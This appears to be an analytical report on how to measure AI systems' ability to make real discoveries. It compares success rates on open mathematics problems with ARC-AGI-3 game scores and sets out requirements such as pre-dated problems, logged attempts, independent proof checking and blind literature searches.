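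The 82.5% average is weak evidence of how h1 would perform on open problems in general. The researchers started with six problems for which another system's results had been reported individually, then compared only the five that all three systems in the study had solved at least once. All 16 of h1's attempts at the sixth failed. Counting that problem as a zero would lower the average to about 69%, and even that figure would apply only to problems that an AI system was already known to be able to solve.

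Detailed instructions can help more than repeated attempts. On the six problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. Each attempt had the same $150 limit. Among other things, the detailed prompts told the model not to give up just because a problem was open.

A similar trade-off appeared in the second round of First Proof. ProofCouncil relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which also took part without a special harness. On the nine problems where both produced an answer, the plain model solved four for about $106 in total and ProofCouncil solved six for $3,186. The two additional solutions therefore cost about $1,540 each.

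### Why the rates run from below 1% to 98%

Some of the studies tested the same models, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of problems matters.

| Problem pool | Did anyone already have an answer? | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | 0 of 68 | 2 of 68 |
| Formal Conjectures, attempted with h1 | No | 8 of 236 | – |
| HorizonMath, unsolved problems | No | 6 of 103 | – |
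| Bolzano's two later collections | Probably not | About 120 of 1,780 | – |
| First Proof, third round | Yes | – | 7 of 10 |
| TheoPhysEval | Yes | – | 49 of 50 |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 2.9% on the Erdős conjectures and 98% on the physics calculations. Spending doesn't explain the difference, since the physics problems cost $2.33 each and the failed attempts at Erdős conjectures cost more than $500. The need to write proofs in Lean may account for part of it, but the larger difference is in the problems themselves. Experts had already solved every physics problem with known techniques, typically in about a day or less, and Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems. Mathematicians had worked on most of the Erdős conjectures for decades without success, and nobody knew whether existing methods were enough to solve them.

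First Proof falls between these extremes. Its problems are solvable by design and have short proofs, but the contributors needed an unusual idea to find those proofs. The organisers of the second round removed problems that were too close to published results, whereas the physics organisers welcomed adaptations of published calculations.

Among the pools without known answers, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the conjectures that Bloom had picked for their difficulty, solving none of the 68. A system with a 6% success rate, roughly what the model achieved on HorizonMath and in Bolzano, would have less than a 2% chance of solving none. Looser checking may explain some of the gap, since HorizonMath accepts formulas without proof and most of Bolzano's solutions are estimates. Neglected problems are also likely to be easier, because a problem can stay open for years if hardly anyone has tried it. *OEIS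 Open* (2026), a benchmark built from conjectures about integer sequences, notes that most of its conjectures have probably received little attention.

A list of open problems also gets harder as AI systems improve, because the easier problems tend to get solved and removed first. Google's agent was given 700 Erdős problems in December 2025, while Bloom chose from the 652 still open the following August. A later system that solved 1% of the remaining problems would probably be stronger than one that solved 1% of the original list.

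## Whether discoveries and puzzle scores agree

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Members of the public had finished about two in five of their attempts at the benchmark's public games within half an hour. The score puzzled OpenAI, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it "scandalous". By September the contrast had reversed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games using its developer's memory features, but settled only two of the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

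The September result is less surprising than the July result. At least two members of the public had completed every game, whereas experts had failed for decades to resolve most of the conjectures. A system could easily be better than most people at both tasks and still score near 100% on the games and 3% on the conjectures. It would be stronger evidence of disagreement if one model beat another on the games but lost to it on open problems. The July result is harder to explain because the model succeeded at the task that looked harder and failed at the one that looked easier.

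### Ten models side by side

The table compares models by their discoveries and puzzle scores. Except in the first two rows, each date is when ARC Prize listed the model. A dash means no published result, or no well-known discovery credited to that exact version.

| Model | Date (2026) | Notable discovery | FrontierMath Erdős | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features |
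|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Spring | Erdős problem 1196 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | Four confirmed answers to questions from theory papers | 0 of 68 | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 0 of 68 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | Cycle double cover conjecture | 0 of 68 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | – | – | 30.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | – | 0 of 68 | – | – |
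| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | Disproof of Erdős problem 1 | 2 of 68 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | – | – | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | – | – | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Creator of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 | – | 70.3% | 100% |

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a history professor's account of the last discovery. GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to identify the sketchbook's creator from public sources and found a new archival source along the way.

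Several of the most famous discoveries are missing because they can't be matched to a model with a puzzle score. Unreleased OpenAI models produced the unit distance result and the October proofs. Alpöge said he found the Riemann proof "working with Claude". That work took months, so it may have involved several versions.

Only GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have a discovery, a result on the fixed list of conjectures and a score on the games. Their results agree in that GPT-6 Astra has the highest game score and is the only one that settled any of the conjectures. With three models, that would happen by chance one time in three. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's two successes and GPT-5.6 Sol's none is also small. If these two models were equally able and two successes fell at random among their 136 attempts, both would go to GPT-6 Astra about a quarter of the time.

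Repeated attempts make it more likely that the difference between the models is real. In Adamczewski and Bloom's published data, GPT-6 Astra solved the same two conjectures in all eight of its other attempts, while the four other models each tried both once and failed.

However, the list may have been slightly unfair to the older models. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August, after people had spent months trying earlier models on them. Problems that GPT-5.5 could solve easily had probably been solved by then, but the public had not yet been able to try GPT-6 Astra. The effect should be smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for only a few weeks.

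### Different abilities

One explanation for the July result is that proofs and games test different abilities. If so, the gap should persist under better test conditions, and some models should lead on one kind of task and trail on the other.

The tasks differ. A conjecture can be stated in full at the start, and nothing changes while the model thinks about it. A player learns a game's rules only by making moves, so it has to choose informative ones and remember the results. Knowing published mathematics helps a great deal with a proof but hardly at all with a game.

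But GPT-5.6 Sol could play other long games. It completed *Pokémon FireRed*, and OpenAI also cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which the model won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its knowledge cutoff. These games are weaker tests of discovering hidden rules, because *Pokémon* guides are widely available online and *Slay the Spire* prints its rules on the cards. OpenAI also had a reason to choose flattering examples. Still, these results make it unlikely that the model was simply unable to act sensibly over many turns.

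Claude Opus 5 would be a useful test case because in July it scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the games. If the abilities are separate, it could still do worse than Sol on open problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not test it. No model in the table beats another on the games and does worse than it on open problems. This is weak evidence against separate abilities because so few models have both scores.

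### An ability hidden by the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with a different harness, as we would expect if the original was hiding an ability. OpenAI's two memory settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it reached 95.35% on the same games with their harness, Schema. Like baseline1, Schema has the model write and test a program that imitates the game.

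The 95.35% is the developers' own figure. They reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, which biases the score upward. But reruns alone are unlikely to explain a jump from 13% to 95%. The result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out this method of learning a game when the harness called for it, but not that the model would have thought of the method itself.

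The proof also came from a more generous set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could use up to 64 agents in parallel, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 the model lost its private reasoning after every move. The July contrast therefore partly reflected the different set-ups. According to The Decoder, Chollet later accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

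The harness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard harness. It also explains GPT-6 Astra's two successes out of 68 less convincingly. The Erdős harness already provided persistent memory, helper agents and a library of papers. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the *OEIS Open* benchmark had tested the same agent design and library on other conjectures, where neither improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. A harness designed specifically for mathematics might still help, as ProofCouncil did in First Proof.

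### Discoveries selected from many attempts

A third explanation is that the public hears about a few successes from a large number of attempts. If so, a model with a celebrated discovery should often do badly on a list of problems fixed in advance. Two models in the table fit this prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and Alpöge credited Claude Fable 5 with an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but neither model settled any of the 68 conjectures.

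A model that can solve 1% of such problems has about a 50% chance of solving none of the 68, so it could score zero and still have produced a famous proof, if that proof was selected from a larger number of attempts.

But selection can't be the whole explanation. It affects how often the public hears of a success, not whether a system can produce a valid proof. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved six previously unsolved problems in HorizonMath, where the testers counted every failure. Selection doesn't explain the low score on the games either, since that score includes every game.

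The contrast was also selected, in a sense. In the same row of ARC Prize's table, GPT-5.6 scores 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A commentator who compared the proof with its ARC-AGI-2 score would have found nothing strange. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them.

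### A lag between the measures

Perhaps both measures track the same progress, but one responds later. If so, when a model is ahead on one measure, its successors should catch up on the other. Scores on the games rose from 7.8% to 62.7% under the standard harness within two months of the cycle double cover proof, which fits this prediction. But which measure rises first depends on the tests chosen. ARC-AGI-2 scores were already above 90% in July, while success on the Erdős list is still rare.

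A single ability would produce this pattern if the tests differed in difficulty. In a simple model of this idea, the odds of success on a hard test are a fixed fraction of the odds on an easier one.

1. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the games corresponds to odds of about 1.68 to 1.
2. Its two successes and 66 failures on the conjectures correspond to odds of about 0.03 to 1, which is 55 times lower.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the games corresponds to odds of about 0.085 to 1. Dividing by 55 gives 0.0015 to 1, or about one conjecture in 650.

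A model with that success rate would have a 90% chance of solving none of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. But such a model would be very unlikely to prove an equally hard conjecture in a single attempt. This estimate is rough, because a game score isn't a true success rate and the ratio of 55 is based on only two solved conjectures.

A lag alone therefore doesn't explain the cycle double cover proof. The proof becomes much less surprising if OpenAI tried the model on hundreds of problems, if the more generous set-up helped, or if the conjecture was easier than those on Bloom's list. Several of these may be true. The proof needed few new ideas. OpenAI's August solutions cost at most $2,000 each, and at that price 650 attempts would cost $1.3 million, which the company could afford.

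The harness and some selection best explain the July result, because the model played much better once it could keep its reasoning, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other problems it failed to solve. The September result is mostly due to the conjectures being much harder than the games.

### Whether proofs and games need the same capabilities

The ARC Prize Foundation argued in December that recent proofs and ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same capabilities. Faisal reports that the foundation listed these capabilities as goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration, and gave the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs as examples.

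Planning, memory and exploration clearly matter in both the ARC-AGI-3 games and mathematics. A long proof requires a system to try approaches, keep track of what failed and return to unfinished parts. But these terms apply to almost any long task, so the overlap doesn't show that a high score on the games predicts success in mathematics. The similarity is less convincing for goal acquisition, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what counts as winning, while a system that attempts the Riemann hypothesis already has the statement it must prove.

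Successes in the puzzle games and in mathematics also follow a similar pattern. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures were similarly uneven, since it solved two of them on every attempt but never solved most of the others. Both results would make sense if success depended mainly on finding one key idea, but they would also appear if the two tasks relied on unrelated abilities that each had a sharp threshold.

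The contrary view is that solving a problem somebody has already formalised isn't invention. The foundation partly agrees. According to Faisal, it described the year's progress as AI working exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them, and it plans to test the creation of new ideas in ARC-AGI-4. Adamczewski and Bloom write that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results a proof depends on, than to prove them.

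Litt's remark can also support the opposite conclusion. The formal statement of a conjecture doesn't include the lemmas, so a system that proves a hard conjecture usually has to find them. Dana Moshkovitz judged that the Unique Games proof contains a completely new construction, which suggests that a system can invent something while working on a problem that people have fully specified. The contrary view is more convincing about choosing the problem, since people chose the conjectures in these examples. Alpöge also supplied much of the strategy for the Riemann proof.

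The sketchbook case is a small exception to the focus on formal problems, because no program could check the answer and nobody specified the useful sources in advance. But a professor chose the question, and the case is a single reported success with no count of failures.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Three models are too few for a useful correlation between game scores and success on open problems. Researchers have much more data on ordinary benchmarks, where models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models tested on both benchmarks in a pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

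Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median correlation between individual benchmarks and the index was 0.90. This figure is high partly because the index includes those same benchmarks.

Other researchers use factor analysis and related methods to look for a few underlying quantities that could account for many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), however, describes an earlier study that found three related factors and another that found two.

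ARC Prize's table allows a similar comparison within the ARC-AGI series, since it lists scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 for 19 models from July to November 2026. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, which is high partly because the list includes small, cheap models as well as the leading ones. Even so, models that do about equally well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can be far apart on the ARC-AGI-3 games, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are.

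### Why rising together is weak evidence

Two test scores can rise together even if the abilities behind them are unrelated. Suppose a company has one team working on mathematics and another on games, and each improves the company's models every month. Later models will do better at both, so the two scores will be highly correlated across models.

A formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose release date contributes variance *V* to each of two scores, and unrelated influences contribute variance *N* to each. The correlation between the scores is then

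*V* / (*V* + *N*)

If *V* is nine times *N*, the correlation is 0.9, even though only the release date links the two scores. Among models released on the same day, *V* is zero, so the correlation is also zero.

Epoch AI warns that its own data includes models released years apart, which will rank the same way on almost any test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date had become the main variable to control for when comparing leading models, and that training compute added little after controlling for it.

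In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%. Models may have become more specialised, but the samples are too small to show it. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest component has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated.

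*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) repeated its analyses separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Several benchmarks use the same AI model as a judge, which the paper considered as another possible source of false agreement. That shouldn't be a problem when comparing ARC-AGI-3 with Lean proofs, because the game determines success in ARC-AGI-3 and a proof checker determines it in Lean.

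Even a correlation that survives these checks has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

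Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in its data, which it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on this pattern were good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. The later Jacobian and Riemann results suggest that the mathematical weakness didn't last, perhaps because general ability spread to mathematics or because Anthropic put more work into it.

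Claude Opus 5's score on the games is ambiguous for the same reason. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not explained the rise to 30.2%. It also reported that training aimed at such tasks was a plausible cause and that independent tests suggested narrower gains. If developers train models for games and mathematics separately, both scores can rise even if training for one doesn't improve performance on the other.

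A better test would compare models released at about the same time by different companies. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came out within five weeks of one another and scored 81.2%, 70.3% and 49.8% with the standard harness. If the games and open problems depend on the same ability, the models should rank in the same order on a new list of open problems. That order would occur by chance one time in six, so a convincing test would need more models and enough solvable problems to tell them apart.

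## What a sound measure of real-world novelty needs

A new list of open problems could show whether models that do well on the games also do well at research, but only if it avoids the faults in the existing evidence. Those faults suggest seven requirements. Three apply before the system runs, three while it runs, and one after it answers.

### Before the system runs

Testers should publish the problems with a date before any system attempts them, so that nobody can choose the target after seeing which problem an AI solved. They also have to settle the exact wording. In Google's run over the Erdős list, a quarter of the answers with a clear verdict correctly answered a question other than the intended one. Where an Erdős problem contained several questions, Adamczewski and Bloom chose one in advance, usually the hardest. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours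 that can cover a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

Experts should also rate each problem's difficulty and importance in advance, because a solution changes how people see the problem, as the very short proof of Erdős problem 1196 did. Bloom judged the problems for FrontierMath Erdős beforehand, but he calls his choice "very personal and subjective". The prizes Erdős offered provide a partial second opinion, since they reflected his own view of a problem's difficulty or importance. Bloom's list includes many problems with no prize and omits some with large ones. Collecting ratings separately from several experts would show how much such judgements vary.

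Because of rediscoveries such as problem 397, the literature should be searched by people who don't know the system's answer. Someone who has just read an impressive proof may want it to be new, and may dismiss an older result because its wording differs. Searching before the run avoids this but takes a lot of work. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 12,151 research problems from 62 sources and labelled 46% of them "unassessed", mostly because the sources didn't claim the problems were open or solved. A much smaller set was checked for use as a test, and a later review still removed one problem whose answer was already in the literature.

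A blind search can miss earlier work that used methods similar to the solution's. The solution to problem 728, for example, used methods similar to those in a 2014 paper, which nobody could have noticed without seeing the solution. A second search, after the run, should therefore look for earlier uses of the same method.

### While the system runs

A sound measure needs a complete log of attempts, including reruns, with the cost of each. Most announcements omit the number of attempts, which readers need to calculate a success rate. Zeng and colleagues disclosed that they had rerun low-scoring games and kept the better results, but readers would need both scores for each rerun game to see how much this raised the total.

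The log should also record human help. For problem 1196 and the Riemann hypothesis, the public depends largely on the participants' own accounts of who did what. A saved record of every prompt, hint and choice between outputs would be better evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty by letting each model work without human guidance in a published harness. Publishing the harness matters because its instructions are also human help.

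A comparison between models and people should give both the same time and tools. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad and at most 30 minutes for each game, while the models had no limit on how long they could reason between moves. The cost comparison also depends on which expenses are included. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost roughly 25 times as much per game as the testers' pay. ARC Prize also prices a human attempt at 0.067 cents by counting only the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy. By that measure, the model would be about 470,000 times as expensive, but the comparison is unfair to the model because the price of running it covers much more than electricity.

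Open problems have no proper human baseline. Mathematicians may have worked on a conjecture for sixty years, but nobody recorded how many hours they spent. A fair trial would give specialists and AI systems the same new problems, library, software and number of hours, and would count the people who failed as well as those who succeeded. The organisers would still have to decide how to count hours for a system that can split its work, since 64 agents running for eight hours do 512 agent-hours of work.

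### Checking the answer

Someone other than the system or its developer should check whether an answer is correct. Google's agent had its own verifier, but most of the answers the verifier passed contained fundamental errors. FrontierMath Erdős uses a separate program, Comparator, which is designed to guard against cheating. It requires the submitted theorem to match the trusted statement exactly, and it rejects a proof that assumes the result or redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial.

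Independent testing matters for game benchmarks too. Five leading AI labs sponsor the development of ARC-AGI-3, which could give the ARC Prize Foundation a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it tests. As a safeguard, the foundation has set up a panel of outside academics to audit its testing process.

### Where the requirements conflict

Fame makes a problem's importance easier to rate but the novelty of its solution harder to judge. Bloom regards the AI solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other well-known Erdős problems as a watershed, partly because mathematicians had already written many papers on those problems. Those papers, with their partial results and methods, are probably in the training data. An open problem has no complete solution to copy, but Adamczewski and Bloom accept that even a famous one may need only a small, overlooked change to existing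 methods. They also accept that experts may take time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

Unpublished problems avoid most of this contamination, but they are scarce. First Proof uses ten in each round. Estimating a success rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 problems, or eight rounds. Once a solution is public, the organisers can't reuse the problem with models that may have trained on that solution. Experts also need to grade each new system's proofs. Testing people on the same problems for comparison would use them up even faster, because anyone who sees a problem might discuss it or type it into a chatbot.

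Lists of open problems also become less useful as tests as their problems are solved. GPT-6 Astra settled five conjectures from Bloom's list across all its attempts, and four of them, problems 1, 126, 548 and 571, are already among the solved problems in Yao and colleagues' test. A later model may learn those solutions in training, so its success on them would be weak evidence that it can solve new problems.

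Formal checking gives very reliable verdicts, but it favours mathematics. Mathematics accounts for 93% of the problems that Yao and colleagues collected, and physics is second with 339 problems. Even so, only 16% of all the problems have a Lean statement. A claim about a drug or a bridge needs an experiment, which costs money, may take months and can give a wrong result by chance.

AI's success rate in mathematics probably overestimates its success rate in biology or engineering. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have enough knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly. If so, mathematics is close to the best case for AI.

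Another difficulty is that an open problem may have no solution of the kind the test accepts. The benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems* asks for objects that a program can check, and its organisers estimate that 10–40% of its 50 problems are unsolvable, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Allowing a model to either prove or disprove a statement removes most of this difficulty. Another remedy is to use questions that were answered only recently.

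### Tests by date

In a test by date, testers withhold from a system everything published after a chosen day and check whether it can reach a discovery made later. They know that the problem has a solution and that nobody had published it by that day.

Yao and colleagues' test, OpenFrontiers-Bench, contains 200 mathematics problems stated in Lean. The researchers located solutions that appeared in 2026 for 110 of them, including the cycle double cover conjecture, and the other 90 were still open. They ran seven models on 50 of the problems, including 40 of the 110 with solutions, under three conditions.

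1. With a closed book, the model has Lean and some mathematical software but can't look anything up.
2. With frozen retrieval, it can also search papers, Wikipedia and a mathematics forum, but only for material that was public before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution.
3. With the live web, it can search the current internet.

Each attempt was limited to three hours, and a solution counted only if two independent checkers accepted the Lean proof. Many agents stopped within minutes, so the researchers also ran a version with repeated prompts to continue. The table shows the results of that version, and its last column excludes problems whose solutions the model might have seen in training.

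| Model | Closed book, of 40 | Frozen retrieval, of 40 | Live web, of 40 | Closed book, without possible leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

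The live-web scores mostly measure search. Across both versions of the test, models solved problems 181 times with the live web, and in 167 of those attempts (92%) they had fetched a source containing the solution. For example, no model solved Erdős problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web. With it, models succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof.

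The best closed-book score was 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%. Of the 53 successes without the live web, 44 were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions and which had the lowest importance rating in the set. The seven models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, and the three-hour limit was much shorter than the 72 hours FrontierMath Erdős allows, so the scores don't show what the best systems could do.

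Some failures also occurred because the agents stopped too early. When they could stop at any time, GPT-6.1 Sol solved two closed-book problems and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved none. Telling them to continue raised these scores to seven and four.

### How later knowledge leaks in

Yao and colleagues give the seven models cutoff dates between June and September 2026, using the release date where a developer had published no cutoff. Some of the solutions were public by then. A developer could also have trained a model on solutions found by its own earlier systems. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems, and the solution materials for 46 of them credit OpenAI models. Removing problems solved by a model's cutoff date, and those whose solutions came from its developer's earlier systems, leaves 15 of the 40 for the OpenAI models and 30 for Anthropic's.

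GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of its 15 remaining problems and only 3 of the 25 excluded ones, so these results show no sign that it benefited from remembered solutions. However, the excluded problems may have been harder, and both samples are small. The rule also wouldn't exclude problems whose solutions a model had learned from another company's outputs.

A test question can reveal its own answer. The researchers found that at least 35 of the original problem files recorded the answer to a solved problem, so they excluded those files from the test. In 47 of their own files, they also rewrote comments that hinted at the answers. AI agents did both reviews of each Lean statement, so the checking is less independent than it first sounds.

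A stricter test would use a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. If the text ended in 1904, for example, testers could give the model the puzzling measurements of the speed of light physicists had then and compare its explanation with Einstein's 1905 theory. Later knowledge could still get in through a misdated book or a modern editor's footnote. It could also get in if the developers used a modern model's answers to teach the model to follow instructions. The testers' choice of measurements would also be a hint, since nobody in 1904 could be sure which puzzles would turn out to matter.

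A failure would also be hard to interpret. Modern models learn from far more text than is available from before 1905, so the model might fail because it was weak in general.

Systems that don't learn from text avoid some of these leaks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that rediscovers differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. The program can't have learned the equations from text, but its developers knew them and may have built in the ideas that lead to them. Lenat had the same worry about his program AM.

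### Correcting reported discoveries for effort

Most discoveries will continue to come from outside controlled tests, so it would help to have a way to learn from collections of reported discoveries. Biologists faced a similar problem with reports of birds eating a new food or finding a new way to get at one, because a single report is weak evidence of how inventive a species is. In 1997 Louis Lefebvre and his co-authors counted such reports for each order, a large group of related species, and corrected for the number of species in the order. They found that orders with relatively large forebrains tended to have more innovations. Later work, including a 2000 study by Nicolakakis and Lefebvre, also corrected for research effort, because a bird that many people watch will produce more reports whatever its ability.

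Suppose one bird species has 40 reported innovations and 8,000 published studies, while another has 10 innovations and 500 studies. The first has more reports, but only 5 per thousand studies, compared with 20 for the second. These rates can be used to compare species, but they aren't success rates, because nobody counted the times a bird tried something new and failed. The comparison is still useful, and the link to forebrain size is some evidence that the counts reflect more than the habits of birdwatchers.

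For AI, the number of users is a poor measure of effort because most users never attempt an open problem. Suppose system A has 100,000 users and 30 discoveries, while system B has 10,000 users and 10 discoveries. B has more than three times as many discoveries per user. But if 0.1% of A's users and 1% of B's work on open problems, each system has 100 people trying, and A has three times as many discoveries per person trying. Users may also move to whichever system has just made a discovery, which would make the number of users partly a result of the system's success.

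Computing power is closer to what a correction needs, but more of it can also let a model solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, whereas watching a bird for longer doesn't make the bird more inventive. Dividing discoveries by computing power therefore shows how efficiently a system makes discoveries, which is useful to a buyer, but not how able the system is with a given amount of computing. Companies would also have to disclose how much of their computing went to open problems.

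The best available measure of effort is the number of problems attempted, such as the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI disclosed it had posed to its model. That number needs an adjustment for difficulty, because a company can improve its success rate by choosing easier problems. Correcting for effort could make collections of discoveries more informative, especially for comparing systems that similar people used over the same months, but it can't replace a log of failures.

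### ARC-AGI-4 and the choice of problems

The ARC Prize Foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may test something closer to invention. After GPT-6 Astra's result in September, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger also associate ARC-AGI-4 with open-ended innovation, but note that no official release material existed when they wrote. Faisal reports a launch date in the first quarter of 2027.

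The ARC Prize Foundation will need to define what it is testing. It has said on its website that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. The Unique Games proof is hard to reconcile with the claim about discovery, but the claim about innovation is harder to assess without a test that would show what counts as innovation. Case and Danger include an example of open-ended invention by their own program, but it is, in their words, a "cherry-picked anecdote", with the same weakness as any other selected success.

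Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath Erdős measures the ability to choose a good problem. Chollet compared learning a game to a child's learning to crawl, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. The child has to work out how to move, and then where it wants to go. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of this second step, because a designer has already chosen the goal. Chollet also said that even a near-perfect score would not show human-level ability, because a game takes five or ten minutes to learn and people keep learning for decades. A researcher choosing a problem may have to judge whether it will still seem worthwhile after a year's work.

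One could test whether an AI system can pose good research questions by asking it for 50, mixing them with 50 from mathematicians and having experts rate them all without knowing where each came from. The experts might favour fashionable questions, so the testers could also count how many had led to worthwhile results five years later, but by then the system would be long out of date. Lenat tried a simpler version in the 1970s when he judged which of the 200 or so concepts from the program AM were worth exploring, but he had written the program himself.

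A test that asks a system to produce problems can't meet the requirement to choose them in advance. The testers could instead choose the judges and set their instructions and the scoring rule before the system runs.

### Three examples against the requirements

The table applies the seven requirements to two benchmarks and to an example of a discovery record, OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release. The ARC-AGI-3 entries refer to the foundation's own runs.

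| Requirement | OpenAI's October release | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed and dated beforehand | No; the company selected the catalogue from its model's output | Yes; the foundation built the games in advance | Yes; Bloom chose 68 conjectures in August 2026 |
| Every attempt logged with its cost | No; the company gave only a rough number of problems | Mostly; the foundation reports scores and costs for whole runs | Yes, including extra attempts outside the score |
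| Correctness checked independently | Partly; complete Lean proofs for 42% of problems | Yes; the game determines success, and outsiders audit the testing | Yes; a separate program checks every proof |
| Blind literature search | None reported | Partly; designers avoided known games but couldn't search the training data | Partly; Bloom's website tracks known solutions |
| Human help recorded | Partly; full prompts for only ten proofs | Yes during play; preparation in training is unknown | Yes; no human guidance, and a published harness |
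| Human comparison with equal time and tools | No | Partly; same games, but different time limits and tools | No |
| Difficulty or importance judged beforehand | No ratings published beforehand | Difficulty only, from tests on people | Yes, by one mathematician |
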